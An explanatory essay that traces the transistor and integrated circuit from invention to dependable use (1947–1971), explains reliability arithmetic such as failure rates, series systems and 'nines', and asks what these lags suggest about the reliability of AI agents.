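# From invention to dependable use: the transistor, the integrated circuit and what past lags say about AI reliability

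## The stages from invention to dependable use

A technology usually works in a laboratory before anyone can rely on it, and the gap can last years or decades. At first, engineers have a single device that they built by hand and got to work for a demonstration. Users need a device that ordinary factories can make in quantity and that fails no more often than its makers promise. The transistor, the small semiconductor switch and amplifier on which modern electronics is based, is a well-known example. The first one worked in 1947, the first integrated circuit (several transistors and other components in one piece of semiconductor) followed in 1958, and engineers came to depend on integrated circuits only some years later.

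AI systems now do many difficult things some of the time. A forecaster who wants to know how soon they will do those things nearly every time might look at how long older technologies took to go from invention to dependable use. Those intervals could turn out to be a worthless guide, since a transistor and a language model fail for very different reasons. Comparing intervals also requires measuring the same thing in each, which takes some definitions.

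### Four milestones

Four milestones mark the path:

- Invention: the first working example of a device or method, usually in a laboratory.
- First use: the first sale or operational service, often in a setting that tolerates failures.
- Dependable use: service in which users know the failure rate, the rate meets a stated requirement, and ordinary producers can reproduce it.
- Diffusion: the spread of the technology among its possible users.

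These stages don't always happen in order, and diffusion can come before dependable use or long after it. By the late 1960s, according to NASA's *Microelectronic Device Data Handbook*, a designer could choose from more than 2,000 off-the-shelf digital integrated circuits, at prices competitive with the conventional circuits they replaced. Yet the handbook, a guide for designers of space systems, recommends more extensive testing the more critical the application. It also suggests that buyers spend some or all of the savings from falling prices on screening out weak devices. By contrast, a component made to a military specification may meet its required failure rate years before other buyers can afford it.

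Studies of innovation lags often don't record when a technology becomes dependable. For example, *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) follows 13 technologies through three points. Invention is the first laboratory test of a prototype. Market introduction, for consumer products, is when people can first buy one. "Widespread commercialisation" is when the number of products in use first reaches 20% of its peak (for power stations, 20% of peak installed capacity). None of these dates depends on how often the product fails, so figures of this kind measure diffusion rather than the time a technology takes to become dependable.

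Definitions are loose even for diffusion. Gross and colleagues found no agreed quantitative definition of any of their three points. The thresholds for wide use they collected from other authors include 10% of eventual market saturation, 25% of global energy supply, and ranges that reach 50% of possible adopters. They also warn against treating the stages as a strict sequence, because research and development usually continues after a product reaches the market.

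### What a claim of reliability has to specify

A claim that a device is dependable is a claim about probability. The entry *reliability* (2015) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, gives the standard definition of reliability as the probability that an item performs as required over a given time interval under given conditions. Adams's NASA tutorial, *Reliability*, breaks this into four parts: a probability, an intended function, a period and a set of conditions. A reliability statement that omits any of them is incomplete. One of his examples is an aircraft navigation unit with a 0.9991 probability of operating as its requirements document specifies for the next 10 hours in flight.

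Each part of the definition can change whether a device counts as reliable. Adams remarks of function that one person's success may be another's failure. NAVSEA, the US Navy's command for ship systems, lists temperature, humidity, shock and vibration as the typical conditions for a part, and a device that runs for years on a laboratory bench may last only a week in a truck. The required probability of success sets the tolerated failure rate, so a probability of 0.9991 allows 9 failures in 10,000. Two buyers may disagree about whether the same device is ready, and both be right, if one accepts one failure in ten and the other only one in a million.

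The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a nearly identical definition for AI in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of its framework for managing AI risk. It distinguishes reliability from accuracy, meaning how close results come to the true values. For an AI model, the "conditions" would include the kind of request, the tools available and whether somebody is trying to mislead it. The tolerated failure rate also matters. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues rated models by the length of task they could finish, measured by the time a skilled human would need. That length was four to six times shorter at 80% success than at 50%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats reliability as a separate property from capability, so that a more capable system is not necessarily more reliable. Its components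 of reliability include consistency over repeated runs and robustness to changed conditions.

### The arithmetic of failure

The simplest model of failure has one number in it, the failure rate λ: the expected number of failures per unit of operating time. Suppose that λ stays constant. Then in every short stretch of time the same fraction of the surviving devices fails, whatever their age, and the survivors dwindle as a lump of radioactive material does. The probability that a device is still working at time t is

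R(t) = e^(−λt)

and the average time to failure is 1/λ. For equipment that people repair and put back into service, engineers call this average the mean time between failures.

Most devices with a constant failure rate fail before the mean lifetime, so the mean overstates how long a typical device lasts. The formulas in NIST's *Exponential* show that if the failure rate is λ, half the devices have failed by 0.693/λ, and only 37% survive to the mean, 1/λ. If the mean is 100 hours, half the devices fail within about 69 hours.

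The mean lifetime also doesn't determine which of two products is more reliable. Adams imagines two manufacturers whose products both last 100 hours on average. The first product has a constant failure rate, while the second has lifetimes that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40 hours. For a 10-hour job, the first works with probability 0.905 and the second with probability 0.988. For a long enough job (over about 121 hours on these numbers), the first is more reliable.

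It is often safe to assume a constant failure rate, within limits. Many products fail at a high rate early on, while the defective units drop out, then at a low and steady rate, then at a rising rate as they wear out. Engineers call this pattern the bathtub curve, and the constant rate describes its flat bottom. NIST defends the constant-rate model by arguing that most systems spend most of their lives in this flat period. If a part has a mean time between failures of a million hours, about 114 years, it fails at a rate of one per million hours during the flat period, but it may wear out long before 114 years have passed.

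Most useful machines have many parts. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability* gives the rule for a series system, one that fails as soon as any part fails, on the assumption that the parts fail independently of one another: multiply the reliabilities and add the failure rates. In symbols,

R(system) = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ and λ(system) = λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ

where the second formula holds because multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. A US military account of reliability engineering on the site of NAVSEA traces the product rule to the German V-1 missile team of the Second World War. Engineers sometimes call it Lusser's law, after the reliability pioneer Robert Lusser.

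If a machine has 10,000 parts and each fails on average once per million hours, the failure rates add up to 10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01 failures per hour. Auburn University's *Dynamic Models* derives the mean time to failure for n equal parts, each with failure rate λ, as 1/(nλ), so this machine fails on average every 100 hours, or about every four days. Even though each part is very reliable, the machine is nearly useless for any job that needs a week without interruption. To raise the mean time to failure to 1,000 hours, the builder must either make every part ten times as reliable or use a tenth as many.

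The same multiplication applies to steps in a task. If a job has 1,000 steps, each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, and any failure ruins the whole job, the chance of completing it is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. At 99% per step, the chance falls to about 1 in 23,000.

The second example is the relevant one for AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task step by step. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant failure rate per minute of the time a human would need for the task. He reasoned that longer tasks contain more steps, each of which can end the attempt. Ord has since given up the proposal because later curve fits suggested that the rate declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues in response that such curves cannot show whether the rate is constant or declining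 within a task. If tasks differ in difficulty, the average over all of them will show a declining rate even when the rate within each task is constant. Similarly, in a batch of sound and weak parts, the weak ones fail first, so the batch seems to improve with age even though no part in it has improved.

Multiplying success rates also underestimates reliability when a system can survive a failure. NIST gives the example of a space probe whose computer has a mean time to failure of 30 months, and so a 45% chance of lasting a two-year mission. Adding an identical spare that stays off until the first computer fails raises the chance to 81%. An agent that notices a mistake and retries the step has something like a spare. But if the second attempt fails for the same reason as the first, the attempts are not independent, and retrying helps much less than the formula suggests.

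### Nines

Engineers often count reliability in nines. A success rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two, 99.9% is three, and each further nine cuts the share of failures tenfold. The scale is useful because percentages can make important differences look small. Raising the success rate of each step from 99.9% to 99.99% adds only 0.09 percentage points, but a job of 1,000 steps that must all succeed goes from usually failing to usually working.

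| Nines per step | Success rate per step | Failures per million steps | Chance that 1,000 steps all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100,000 | practically nil |
| 2 | 99% | 10,000 | 0.004% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1,000 | 37% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 100 | 90% |
| 5 | 99.999% | 10 | 99% |

Two nines for the whole job therefore require five nines for each step, so a count of nines needs a unit, such as per step, per task, per hour or per mile. The navigation unit's 0.9991 is three nines over 10 hours. If its failure rate is constant, its chance of lasting 1,000 hours is about 91%, which is barely one nine.

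Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described progress in that field to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as a "march of nines". He said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and that each later nine takes the same amount of work again. The claim about equal work is an engineer's rough impression, and Karpathy was unsure whether his own team had gained two nines or three in about five years. The work needed to reach another nine, and to prove that it has been reached, will differ from one technology to the next.

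### Where the clock starts and stops

The length of a lag depends on which events mark its start and end, as the solar cell shows. Researchers established the photovoltaic effect in selenium in the late 1870s. Bell Laboratories built a silicon cell in 1954, and in 1955 it used a module of such cells outdoors to power telephone lines in Georgia. That first outdoor use came one year after the silicon cell, but more than 75 years after the effect was established. Gross and colleagues give a third figure, 37 years, because they measure from the 1954 cell to the first commercial units that supplied the electricity grid. All three figures are correct, so a writer arguing that innovation is slow or fast could pick whichever one supports the argument.

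Disputes of this sort can look like disputes about the facts. When Patel asked why self-driving had taken a decade, Karpathy disputed both the start and the end of that period. He said that the first demonstrations went back to the 1980s, and that the work would not be finished until cars drove themselves on such a scale that people no longer needed a licence.

The transistor raises the same difficulty. The lag before dependable integrated circuits is eleven years shorter if it is measured from the integrated circuit's invention in 1958 instead of the transistor's in 1947. The end date depends on whose requirement counts, since the maker of a portable radio and the builder of a missile's guidance computer would have considered the technology dependable at very different dates.

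## From the first transistor to the first integrated circuit, 1947 to 1961

The transistor came out of a search for something more reliable than the vacuum tube. A tube amplifies a signal by controlling a stream of electrons from a hot electrode inside an evacuated bulb, and it deteriorates with use. A telephone circuit from New York to Los Angeles contained about 10,000 tubes, according to Bell Laboratories Record's *The Transistor* (1958), a ten-year review by staff of AT&T's Bell Telephone Laboratories. *Key Steps to the Integrated Circuit* (Melliar-Smith, Haggan and Troutman, 1997) recounts that Mervin Kelly, who set up the laboratories' solid-state research group in 1945, feared that unreliable tubes would limit the growth of the telephone system. He wanted an amplifier made from a solid piece of material, with nothing in it to burn out. His group had one working in December 1947, but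 it was erratic, and nobody knew how to make two alike.

### How the first transistor worked, and why copies differed

The first transistor used germanium, a semiconductor. A pure semiconductor conducts electricity poorly, but traces of other elements change how it conducts. Some elements add spare electrons, which carry negative charge, and make the material n-type. Others leave gaps where electrons are missing, called holes, which move through the material as positive charges would. Material with a surplus of holes is p-type. The boundary between the two types, called a junction, lets current pass easily in only one direction.

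John Bardeen and Walter Brattain built their transistor from a slab of n-type germanium with a very thin p-type layer on its upper surface. One electrode, the base, connected to the underside. Two strips of gold foil, the emitter and the collector, pressed on the top about 40 micrometres apart, roughly half the width of a hair. According to IEEE Spectrum's *How the First Transistor Worked*, a small positive voltage on the emitter pushes holes into the surface layer, where they spread sideways before sinking into the slab. The collector has a much larger negative voltage and is close enough to attract many of them. As the holes gather beneath the collector, they weaken the barrier at the junction there, which lets a large current flow between base and collector. The transistor thus amplifies a small change in the emitter's current into a large change in the collector's.

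The first transistor depended on a thin surface layer and two contacts held in place by a makeshift spring. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Surface State Job*, Brattain measured amplification of about a hundredfold on 16 December 1947, but only after wiggling the device into the right position.

Kaufman, Kesler and colleagues (2023), in *Echoes of the Past*, describe how hard it still is to build a point-contact transistor. Their first attempt, with two tungsten needles on a germanium wafer, barely behaved as a transistor and gave no gain. They then made a gold-foil wedge like Brattain's but could not make the gap as narrow as his; theirs was 200 to 250 micrometres. The wedge gave one promising reading, probably because of a lucky placement, but they could not repeat it.

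Early manufacturers got more gain by "forming" the collector, or sending a brief pulse of heavy current through it. Researchers have never fully verified why this works. Kaufman and colleagues found several recipes for forming in the old literature, all with a low yield (the share of manufactured units that work when tested). Thomas Misa, a historian of technology, told IEEE Spectrum that makers just threw out the units that failed.

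Heating germanium sometimes changed its electrical resistance drastically. Bell Labs staff could not find the cause, so they blamed the effect on "thermium" and a related fault on "deathnium". Both faults turned out to come from minute amounts of copper on the surface of the crystal. Surfaces were a general problem because their important properties usually depend on a film of foreign material no more than a few atoms thick. Bell Laboratories Record describes such films as extremely difficult to remove, identify or reproduce. Yet the first transistor design to go into manufacture had no seal against the air.

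Jack Morton, who led the team developing the transistor for practical use, sorted these troubles into three faults in *Present Status of Transistor Development* (1952). Reproducibility was bad because units meant to be alike varied considerably. Reliability was poor because the properties of many devices changed suddenly and inexplicably with time and temperature. Other devices stayed extremely stable, so some early transistors were already good, but nobody could produce them consistently. Designability was poor because engineers could not yet use the theory to design a transistor for a particular circuit, and gain, noise, frequency range and power all had narrow limits.

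Other companies found it even harder. In 1949 Hughes, which needed transistors for its Falcon missile, hired an engineer, Sandy Barnes, to copy Bell's devices. Bell had published their design and performance but almost nothing about how to make them. Barnes's only guide was two paragraphs on processing in a technical article, according to SMECC's history of the effort, *Duplicating Ma Bell's Cooking*.

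### Removing the faults one at a time

The junction transistor did not need two delicate point contacts set very close together, because its current passes through the body of the crystal instead of along its surface. William Shockley, who headed the semiconductor group, worked out the idea in January 1948, a few weeks after the first transistor (Riordan and Hoddeson, 1997, *Minority Carriers and the First Two Transistors*). The device has three layers, such as a thin p-type layer between two n-type ones. A small current in the middle layer controls a much larger one that crosses all three.

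Accounts differ on how much this helped. IEEE Spectrum calls the junction transistor more rugged and reliable than its predecessor. Melliar-Smith and colleagues, who worked on semiconductors at Bell Labs' successor company, write that the first junction transistors had much more stable electrical characteristics but were no more reliable. These accounts could both be right if the type's reputation for reliability came from later, better-made junction transistors. In the early ones, the edges of the junctions were still exposed at the surface, where dirt and moisture could reach them.

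Zone refining removed impurities from inside the crystal. An operator melted a narrow zone of a germanium bar and moved it slowly along the bar. Most impurities stayed in the liquid, so they travelled with the zone to the end of the bar, which could be cut off. Molten silicon attacks any container, so engineers refined it without one, in an upright rod where surface tension held the molten zone between two solid parts. By 1958 the best crystals had as few as ten dislocations (a type of structural flaw) per square centimetre, compared with a million or more in most crystalline materials.

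Even pure crystals had contaminated surfaces. Engineers traced the instability of one early type of junction transistor to small amounts of ionic impurities combined with moisture. They solved this by repeatedly flushing each transistor with dry gas, pumping out the interior and sealing it in an airtight case. This was expensive, and it removed an expected advantage over tubes. *Crystal Triode*, an early magazine report on the transistor, had predicted that transistors would become cheaper than tubes partly because they needed no evacuation, the most difficult step in making a tube.

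Silicon eventually offered a way round the problem. In May 1954, Texas Instruments surprised the industry by announcing working silicon transistors. Silicon devices tolerate more heat than germanium ones, and silicon also grows a tough, glassy oxide. Germanium's oxide is much less useful, and Brattain had accidentally washed it off in one of the experiments that led to the first transistor. Silicon's advantage took years to exploit, but manufacturers were later able to put silicon transistors in cheap plastic packages, while germanium transistors always needed the costly seal.

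Diffusion let manufacturers control the thickness of a transistor's layers, and the middle layer must be thin for the transistor to be fast. The crystal sits in a hot vapour of the desired impurity, whose atoms soak in from the surface to a depth that depends on temperature and time. Calvin Fuller of Bell Labs published studies of the method in 1952. Two years later his colleague C. A. Lee used it to make a germanium transistor that worked up to 500 megahertz, ten times the limit of the best transistors made by the older alloying method. Bell Laboratories Record says diffusion made the placement of impurities roughly ten times more precise, but adds that researchers needed several years to identify and eliminate the contaminants that came in with the desired impurities.

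In 1955 Carl Frosch and Lincoln Derick, also at Bell Labs, found that a thin layer of silicon dioxide blocks some impurities. If an engineer etches a window in the oxide, those impurities enter the silicon only there. Soon afterwards, others at Bell Labs used a light-sensitive coating to protect chosen areas of the oxide from etching, so a photographic pattern could set the shape of the windows. Manufacturers could now control where on a wafer each part of a transistor formed, as well as how deep it went.

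Manufacturers used these methods in the late 1950s to make the mesa transistor, named for its flat-topped shape. After diffusing the layers, they covered the active area with wax and etched away the surrounding silicon with acid. The transistors performed very well, but the etching left all the junctions exposed, and dust, process residues and fingerprints easily contaminated them. The contamination caused failures in service and lowered factory yields. Reliability problems threatened the future of Fairchild Semiconductor, a young California company that sold mesa transistors, according to the Computer History Museum's *Who Invented the Transistor?*.

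### The planar process

Jean Hoerni, a Swiss physicist at Fairchild, solved the problem by keeping the silicon flat and leaving its oxide on. In his planar process, the manufacturer:

1. grows a layer of oxide over the whole wafer;
2. uses the photographic method to open windows in the oxide;
3. diffuses impurities into the silicon through the windows.

Repeating these steps with other windows and impurities builds up the layers of the transistor. The impurities also spread slightly sideways under the edges of each window, so the junctions reach the surface beneath the oxide, which keeps dirt off them. Hoerni applied for a patent on 1 May 1959.

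By the same year, M. M. Atalla's group at Bell Labs had found evidence that clean oxide protects a silicon surface, but they had trouble controlling their process or reproducing its results. Hoerni showed in 1960 that leaving the masking oxide in place greatly improved reliability with no further treatment. Melliar-Smith and colleagues stress that Bell Labs had already developed every step of the planar process. Fairchild added a way of combining them. The first planar transistors performed slightly worse than mesa transistors, but their high yield, low cost and reliability made up for it.

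The planar process mattered as much for manufacturing as for the individual device. The Computer History Museum describes transistor production as partly handcraft before it and automated and high-volume after it. Ordinary producers can reproduce a low failure rate far more easily when the process itself protects every junction than when they must rely on workers not touching the silicon.

### Who bought transistors before they were dependable

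Buyers were using transistors before the planar process was available. Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, began making point-contact transistors in 1951, and in 1952 the telephone system started using them in equipment that chose routes for long-distance calls. Unreliable transistors were easier to tolerate there because the same corporation designed them, made them and ran the network. It could select good units and replace bad ones without promising a failure rate to an outside customer.

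Hearing aids were the main early consumer product to use transistors. They needed little power, which suited the transistor, which *Crystal Triode* rated at about 25 thousandths of a watt. Bell Labs built a demonstration model whose battery lasted ten times as long as a comparable tube model's. *The Revolution In Your Pocket*, in Invention & Technology, explains that batteries for tube hearing aids were so expensive that the savings justified the high price of transistors. A failure inconvenienced the wearer but seldom did worse harm.

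Portable radios followed in 1954. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments wanted a mass market and pushed for a pocket radio that used germanium transistors, rather than wait until his company could mass-produce its new silicon ones. Radio listeners, like hearing-aid wearers, benefited from small size and long battery life and could tolerate an occasional repair.

The armed forces had more to lose from a failure but also more to gain, because military aircraft carried ever larger loads of heavy, hot tubes. By 1952 manufacturers had made about 90,000 point-contact transistors and sold them mainly to the military, according to History of Computer Communications. Military suppliers compensated for unreliable parts by inspecting them. The computer maker Univac began using transistors about 1956, in machines that included the ground-based Athena missile computer. Bolton (2014), in *Semiconductor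 Technology Progression at Univac/Sperry/Unisys/LMCO in Minnesota*, recalls that suppliers who had proved they could make a reliable device did not always do so consistently. Univac therefore tested samples from incoming lots, and sometimes every unit. Melliar-Smith and colleagues describe the relationship between manufacturers and users as close to "buyer beware", with users finding as many of the general reliability problems as manufacturers did.

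Sales still grew quickly. Radio & Television News (1956) reports sales of somewhat less than a million transistors in 1953, over a million in 1954 and over three million in 1955. Radio-Electronics (1957) puts the 1956 figure at about 13 million. Makers of new radios and televisions were then using some 250 million tubes a year, so the transistor still had a small share of the market. But its use was spreading while manufacturers were still finding out why transistors failed.

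Opinions of the transistor's reliability still differed in 1958. That June, *The Technological Impact of Transistors* (Morton and Pietenpol, 1958) listed reliability among the transistor's important features. The same month, Kelly, by then president of Bell Labs, wrote in *Bell Laboratories Record* that much research remained before transistors would give the indefinite, trouble-free life that theory allowed. Kelly was judging them by the needs of a telephone system, where equipment was expected to last for many years.

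### The tyranny of numbers

By the late 1950s a careful manufacturer could make excellent individual transistors. Western Electric built the 2N559 transistor for the Nike Zeus anti-missile programme. Melliar-Smith and colleagues report that a Bell Labs engineer heated samples until they failed, then extrapolated to normal temperatures to estimate a rate of 10 failures per billion hours of operation. They date the result to 1957, although the paper they cite for the test method appeared in 1961.

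At that rate, a computer with 10,000 transistors would have a transistor failure on average once every 10,000 hours, or about every 14 months. But the computer also has resistors, capacitors and diodes, and all these parts have to be joined together. Suppose it has 100,000 joints and each fails on average once in 10 million hours. Joint failures alone would then stop the machine every 100 hours on average, and perfect transistors would lengthen the average time between failures by only about one hour. Even if workers made 99.99% of the joints correctly, each new machine would also leave the factory with ten bad ones on average.

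These numbers are only illustrative, but they show the problem that Morton called the "tyranny of numbers". In a talk at Texas Instruments on the 50th anniversary of the integrated circuit, Phipps (2008) recalled Morton's explanation that large equipment contained many interfaces between dissimilar materials, and that manufacturers had only loose control over the processes that made the components, terminals and interconnections. Phipps added that by the mid-1950s engineers were considering equipment with thousands of circuits, which also made assembly cost, size and weight a problem. Improving one kind of part does little for the reliability of such equipment once other parts cause most of the failures.

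Engineers could make the joints better or use fewer of them. The US government was paying for many projects to shrink electronic circuits, especially after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. Jack Kilby, an engineer who joined Texas Instruments in 1958, thought the projects he had seen were "kluges", clumsy improvisations that did not address the real problem.

### Kilby's circuit and Noyce's

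Kilby's answer was to make all the components of a circuit out of the same material. In July 1958 he wrote in his notebook that resistors, capacitors, transistors and diodes could all go on a single slice of silicon, and he spent the next five pages showing how. Manufacturers had little reason to make a resistor from a semiconductor, since ordinary resistors were cheaper. But if every component is part of one slice, nobody has to make each one separately, package it and mount it on a board.

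By the end of August, Kilby had a simplified version of the circuit, which showed that the idea worked. He had eliminated separate components, but the parts of the circuit still had to be connected by hand with thin, individually bonded wires. These wires took up more space than the circuit itself.

Robert Noyce, one of Fairchild's founders, proposed his own version in January 1959 while considering what else Hoerni's process might make possible. On a planar wafer, the insulating oxide covers the components. Noyce realised that a manufacturer could deposit a film of aluminium or gold on top of the oxide. The metal would touch the silicon only through windows in the oxide, and etching away the unwanted metal by the photographic method would leave a pattern of flat wires.

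This version suited mass production because it turned wiring into one more step in treating the wafer. Bonding wires takes more work with each connection, whereas a single photographic pattern in a metal film makes every connection on every circuit on the wafer at once, so an extra connection adds almost no work. The film needs a flat surface and an insulating layer, and the planar process supplied both. According to Bolton, one of the first single-chip circuits Univac developed, a simple logic gate from 1963, had 7 resistors, 13 diodes and 4 transistors on a chip a twentieth of an inch square. Previously, workers would have had to join those 24 components one by one.

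Fairchild and Texas Instruments fought over the patents into the mid-1960s and then settled, each keeping rights to different aspects of the invention. Integrated circuits were on sale by about 1961. The first products were simple, expensive logic circuits, and for several years most went to military buyers.

Many engineers doubted that larger integrated circuits would ever be practical. Yields as low as 20% were fairly common for single transistors. If each transistor on a chip had an independent 20% chance of working, a circuit with four of them would work about once in 600 tries, and one with a hundred would practically never work. The same multiplication seemed to rule out reliable circuits. But the assumption of independence was wrong, at least for yield. Defects tended to cluster, leaving large areas of a wafer almost perfect, and a circuit in a good area was nearly as likely to work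 as a single transistor there. The industry took several years to establish this.

### What the eleven years measure

The main events of the period came between 5 and about 14 years after the first transistor.

| Event | Year | Years after the first transistor |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors enter telephone switching | 1952 | 5 |
| Texas Instruments announces silicon transistors | 1954 | 7 |
| Kilby builds an integrated circuit | 1958 | 11 |
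| Hoerni applies for a patent on the planar process | 1959 | 12 |
| Noyce designs a circuit with deposited wiring | 1959 | 12 |
| Integrated circuits are on sale | about 1961 | about 14 |

Part of the 11 years between the first transistor and the first integrated circuit was spent waiting for a new idea, rather than making transistors more reliable. Kilby did not have reliable planar transistors to work with, since he built his circuit before Hoerni applied for his patent. The integrated circuit was a second invention that solved a different problem, because it reduced the number of separate joints instead of making each transistor less likely to fail. Without it, transistors would presumably have kept improving, but the builders of large computers would still have had to worry about 100,000 joints.

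Morton's career supports this reading. In *How Bell Labs Missed the Microchip*, Riordan (2006) credits him with leading the effort that turned the transistor from a research curiosity into a reliable commercial product, but blames him for failing to recognise the potential of microchips. If the integrated circuit had simply been the last stage in making transistors reliable, Morton, who had described the problem it solved, should have been among the first to see it coming.

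Invention and reliability work overlapped in the planar process. Hoerni developed it to protect the junctions of single transistors with a layer of oxide, and Noyce then used that layer to insulate the wiring of his integrated circuit. Without this reliability work, Fairchild would have had no flat, insulated surface on which to deposit the metal. Factories needed it to make integrated circuits, although the first working one was built without it. Kilby and Noyce also had their ideas within about six months of each other, at different companies, which suggests that a decade of progress in materials and processing had made the invention feasible.

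The transistor can still be assigned its own reliability lag. If one carefully made type with a very low failure rate is enough, the lag was about 10 years, taking 1957 as the date for the 2N559. If ordinary manufacturers had to be able to achieve something similar, the planar process of 1959 is a better marker, and the lag was at least 12 years. The similarity between these figures and the 11 years to Kilby's circuit is a coincidence. The integrated circuit, counting from 1958, reached first use by 1961, in about three years, compared with four or five for the transistor. Kilby later attributed this speed to the new device's ability to draw on the mainstream work of the semiconductor industry. But the circuits on sale in 1961 were not yet dependable, and many engineers still expected each transistor added to a chip to make it more likely to fail.

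## How integrated circuits became dependable, 1961 to 1971

In 1961 integrated circuits were expensive, and nobody had run enough of them for long enough to know how often they failed. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor firm, decided against using them in its new 360 series of computers, according to Slomovic's *Anteing Up* (1988), a study of the US government's role in the industry. NASA and the Air Force took the risk instead. In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype of its Apollo guidance computer, which would help astronauts navigate to the Moon, would use integrated circuits. The Air Force soon announced the same choice for the guidance package of Minuteman II, a nuclear missile.

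The Air Force's main problem was the number of parts in its equipment. Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, written about 1965, reports a twelvefold rise in active components (tubes and transistors) between the B-17 bomber and the B-58. At one stage after the Second World War, complex airborne equipment ran for only minutes between failures. In 1958 the Air Force asked for new devices at least ten times as reliable as existing components. The Army and Navy were paying for schemes to pack components more tightly, but the Air Force thought these offered too little reliability. The Army's modules, for example, still contained separate parts that had to be joined.

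### The Minuteman component programme

Minuteman missiles stood in underground silos, ready to launch at the first sign of an attack. Their gyroscopes took hours to warm up, so many of the electronic systems had to run continuously, perhaps for years. In late 1959, before choosing integrated circuits for the missile, the Air Force began a programme to improve the individual components. Autonetics, the North American Aviation division responsible for the guidance system, directed the work.

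Electronic Design's *Firms Seek Ultrareliability For Minuteman Missile Program* (2000), which reprints a 1960 report, gives the target as about 100 times the existing reliability. With parts that much better, a machine that failed about every four days would fail about every 14 months.

The programme worked roughly as follows:

1. Autonetics stationed its own specialists at each component maker's plant to watch how the parts were made.
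2. It gave every component a serial number and kept a record of its manufacturing history, so that engineers could trace a failed part to its origins.
3. Engineers tested components and examined the failures to find their causes.
4. Makers changed the design, the material or the process to remove each cause.

The records and inspections were expensive. A diode that normally cost 2 cents cost the programme closer to $2.

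In Goldberg and Vaccaro's *Physics of Failure in Electronics* (1966), the proceedings of a 1965 symposium, Captain J. F. Wiesner of the Air Force explained why reliability testing had to change for Minuteman II. For Minuteman I, engineers had relied partly on life tests, in which they ran components and counted how many failed. The new missile needed failure rates so low that a life test would have required an impractically large sample. Component makers therefore raised the temperature, voltage or vibration in steps until something broke, corrected the weak point and repeated the test. If the device survived the stress that had broken it before, the programme assumed it had also become more reliable in normal use.

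Berger, Keen and Schnable of Philco, an electronics manufacturer, warned at the same symposium that this assumption could be wrong, because a high enough stress may cause failures that would never happen in service. To address this, the Air Force paid for a parallel study of the physics and chemistry of failure, which examined tens of thousands of components. If engineers understood why a part had failed under stress, they could judge whether it would fail that way in a silo.

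About 1964, Autonetics found that some joints between gold wires and aluminium pads in its integrated circuits were failing. Some opened permanently, while others opened and closed, and a static charge on the case was enough to close a few of them. Autonetics engineers Browning, Colteryahn and Cummings tested the circuits above their rated voltage, but this didn't reveal which good joints would later fail. They then cut through between 500 and 1,000 joints, polished and etched them, and looked at them under a microscope. Every device had a layer of gold-aluminium compounds in its joints, despite small differences in how the devices were made. The engineers concluded that the failures were very probably associated with this layer. An electrical test before delivery could not have screened out the bad joints, so the makers had to change how they made them.

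Manufacturers also used burn-in, running finished parts under stress so that weak ones failed before delivery. The step-stress tests, by contrast, helped them remove the causes of weakness.

It is harder to establish how close the components came to their targets. Wiesner wrote that the programme helped improve Minuteman II's reliability, but he published no failure rates and warned that the numbers in his charts were illustrative. Complete equipment provides some indirect evidence. One computer built for Minuteman's launch-control sites ran around the clock and averaged more than 25,000 hours, or nearly three years, between failures.

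### Apollo's single logic gate

The Apollo computer's designers, at the Instrumentation Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built all its logic from one kind of circuit, the NOR gate. A NOR gate's output is on only when all its inputs are off, and enough of these gates connected together can carry out any logical operation. In Goldberg and Vaccaro's volume, Jayne Partridge, Eldon Hall and David Hanley of the laboratory described how they bought the gates. They considered it essential to buy one part in large quantities, because otherwise they could not quickly prove that a new device had a low failure rate. The gate was also simple enough for engineers to diagnose many faults by measuring it from outside the package.

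MIT began by testing samples from several manufacturers up to and slightly beyond the extremes of normal use. It told each manufacturer what had failed and why, and repeated the tests until the obvious faults were gone. Only manufacturers that passed could supply gates for the computer, and they had to use the process that had produced the approved samples.

The gates then arrived in lots of up to 5,000. Raytheon, the contractor that carried out the tests, put a serial number on every gate and:

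1. inspected it and measured its electrical behaviour;
2. heated and cooled it, checked the package for leaks, baked it and spun it in a centrifuge;
3. ran it under power and measured it again;
4. shook and opened up a sample from the lot;
5. analysed the failures and compared each kind with a limit for the whole lot.

The last step, judging a whole lot by the units that failed, is unusual. Partridge and her colleagues found that discarding those units reliably removed only some kinds of fault. A centrifuge may break a weak wire bond, but corrosion can take more than a year to break a connection, so most of the affected gates will pass a short test. If even one gate fails early from corrosion, many of the survivors probably have the same weakness, because the cause is usually poor washing, drying or storage that affected the whole lot. MIT therefore set the strictest limits on the faults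 that screening was least able to remove. It could accept a lot with many easily detected failures but return one with a few failures of a kind that screening often missed. It based the limits on a study of more than 200,000 gates.

MIT compared three manufacturers, which it called A, B and C. About 0.3% of A's gates failed in the stress tests. B's failed about five times as often and C's about ten times as often. Gates from the same manufacturers then went into service at the computer's normal operating conditions. By 30 August 1965, A's had run without an operational failure for long enough to show with 90% confidence that their failure rate was below 0.0018% per 1,000 hours. B's and C's gates continued to fail from the slow-acting faults that screening could not remove.

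The figure for A equals 18 failures per billion hours, and it is an upper limit, so the true rate may have been lower. At that limit, a computer with 5,000 such gates would average one gate failure about every 11,000 hours, and the chance of a gate failing during a two-week mission would be about 3%. MIT had considered letting astronauts replace faulty modules in flight, or giving them a second computer, but dropped both ideas after seeing how rarely the gates failed. Engineers could now rely on the failure rate enough to base a design on it, which is much of what dependable use requires.

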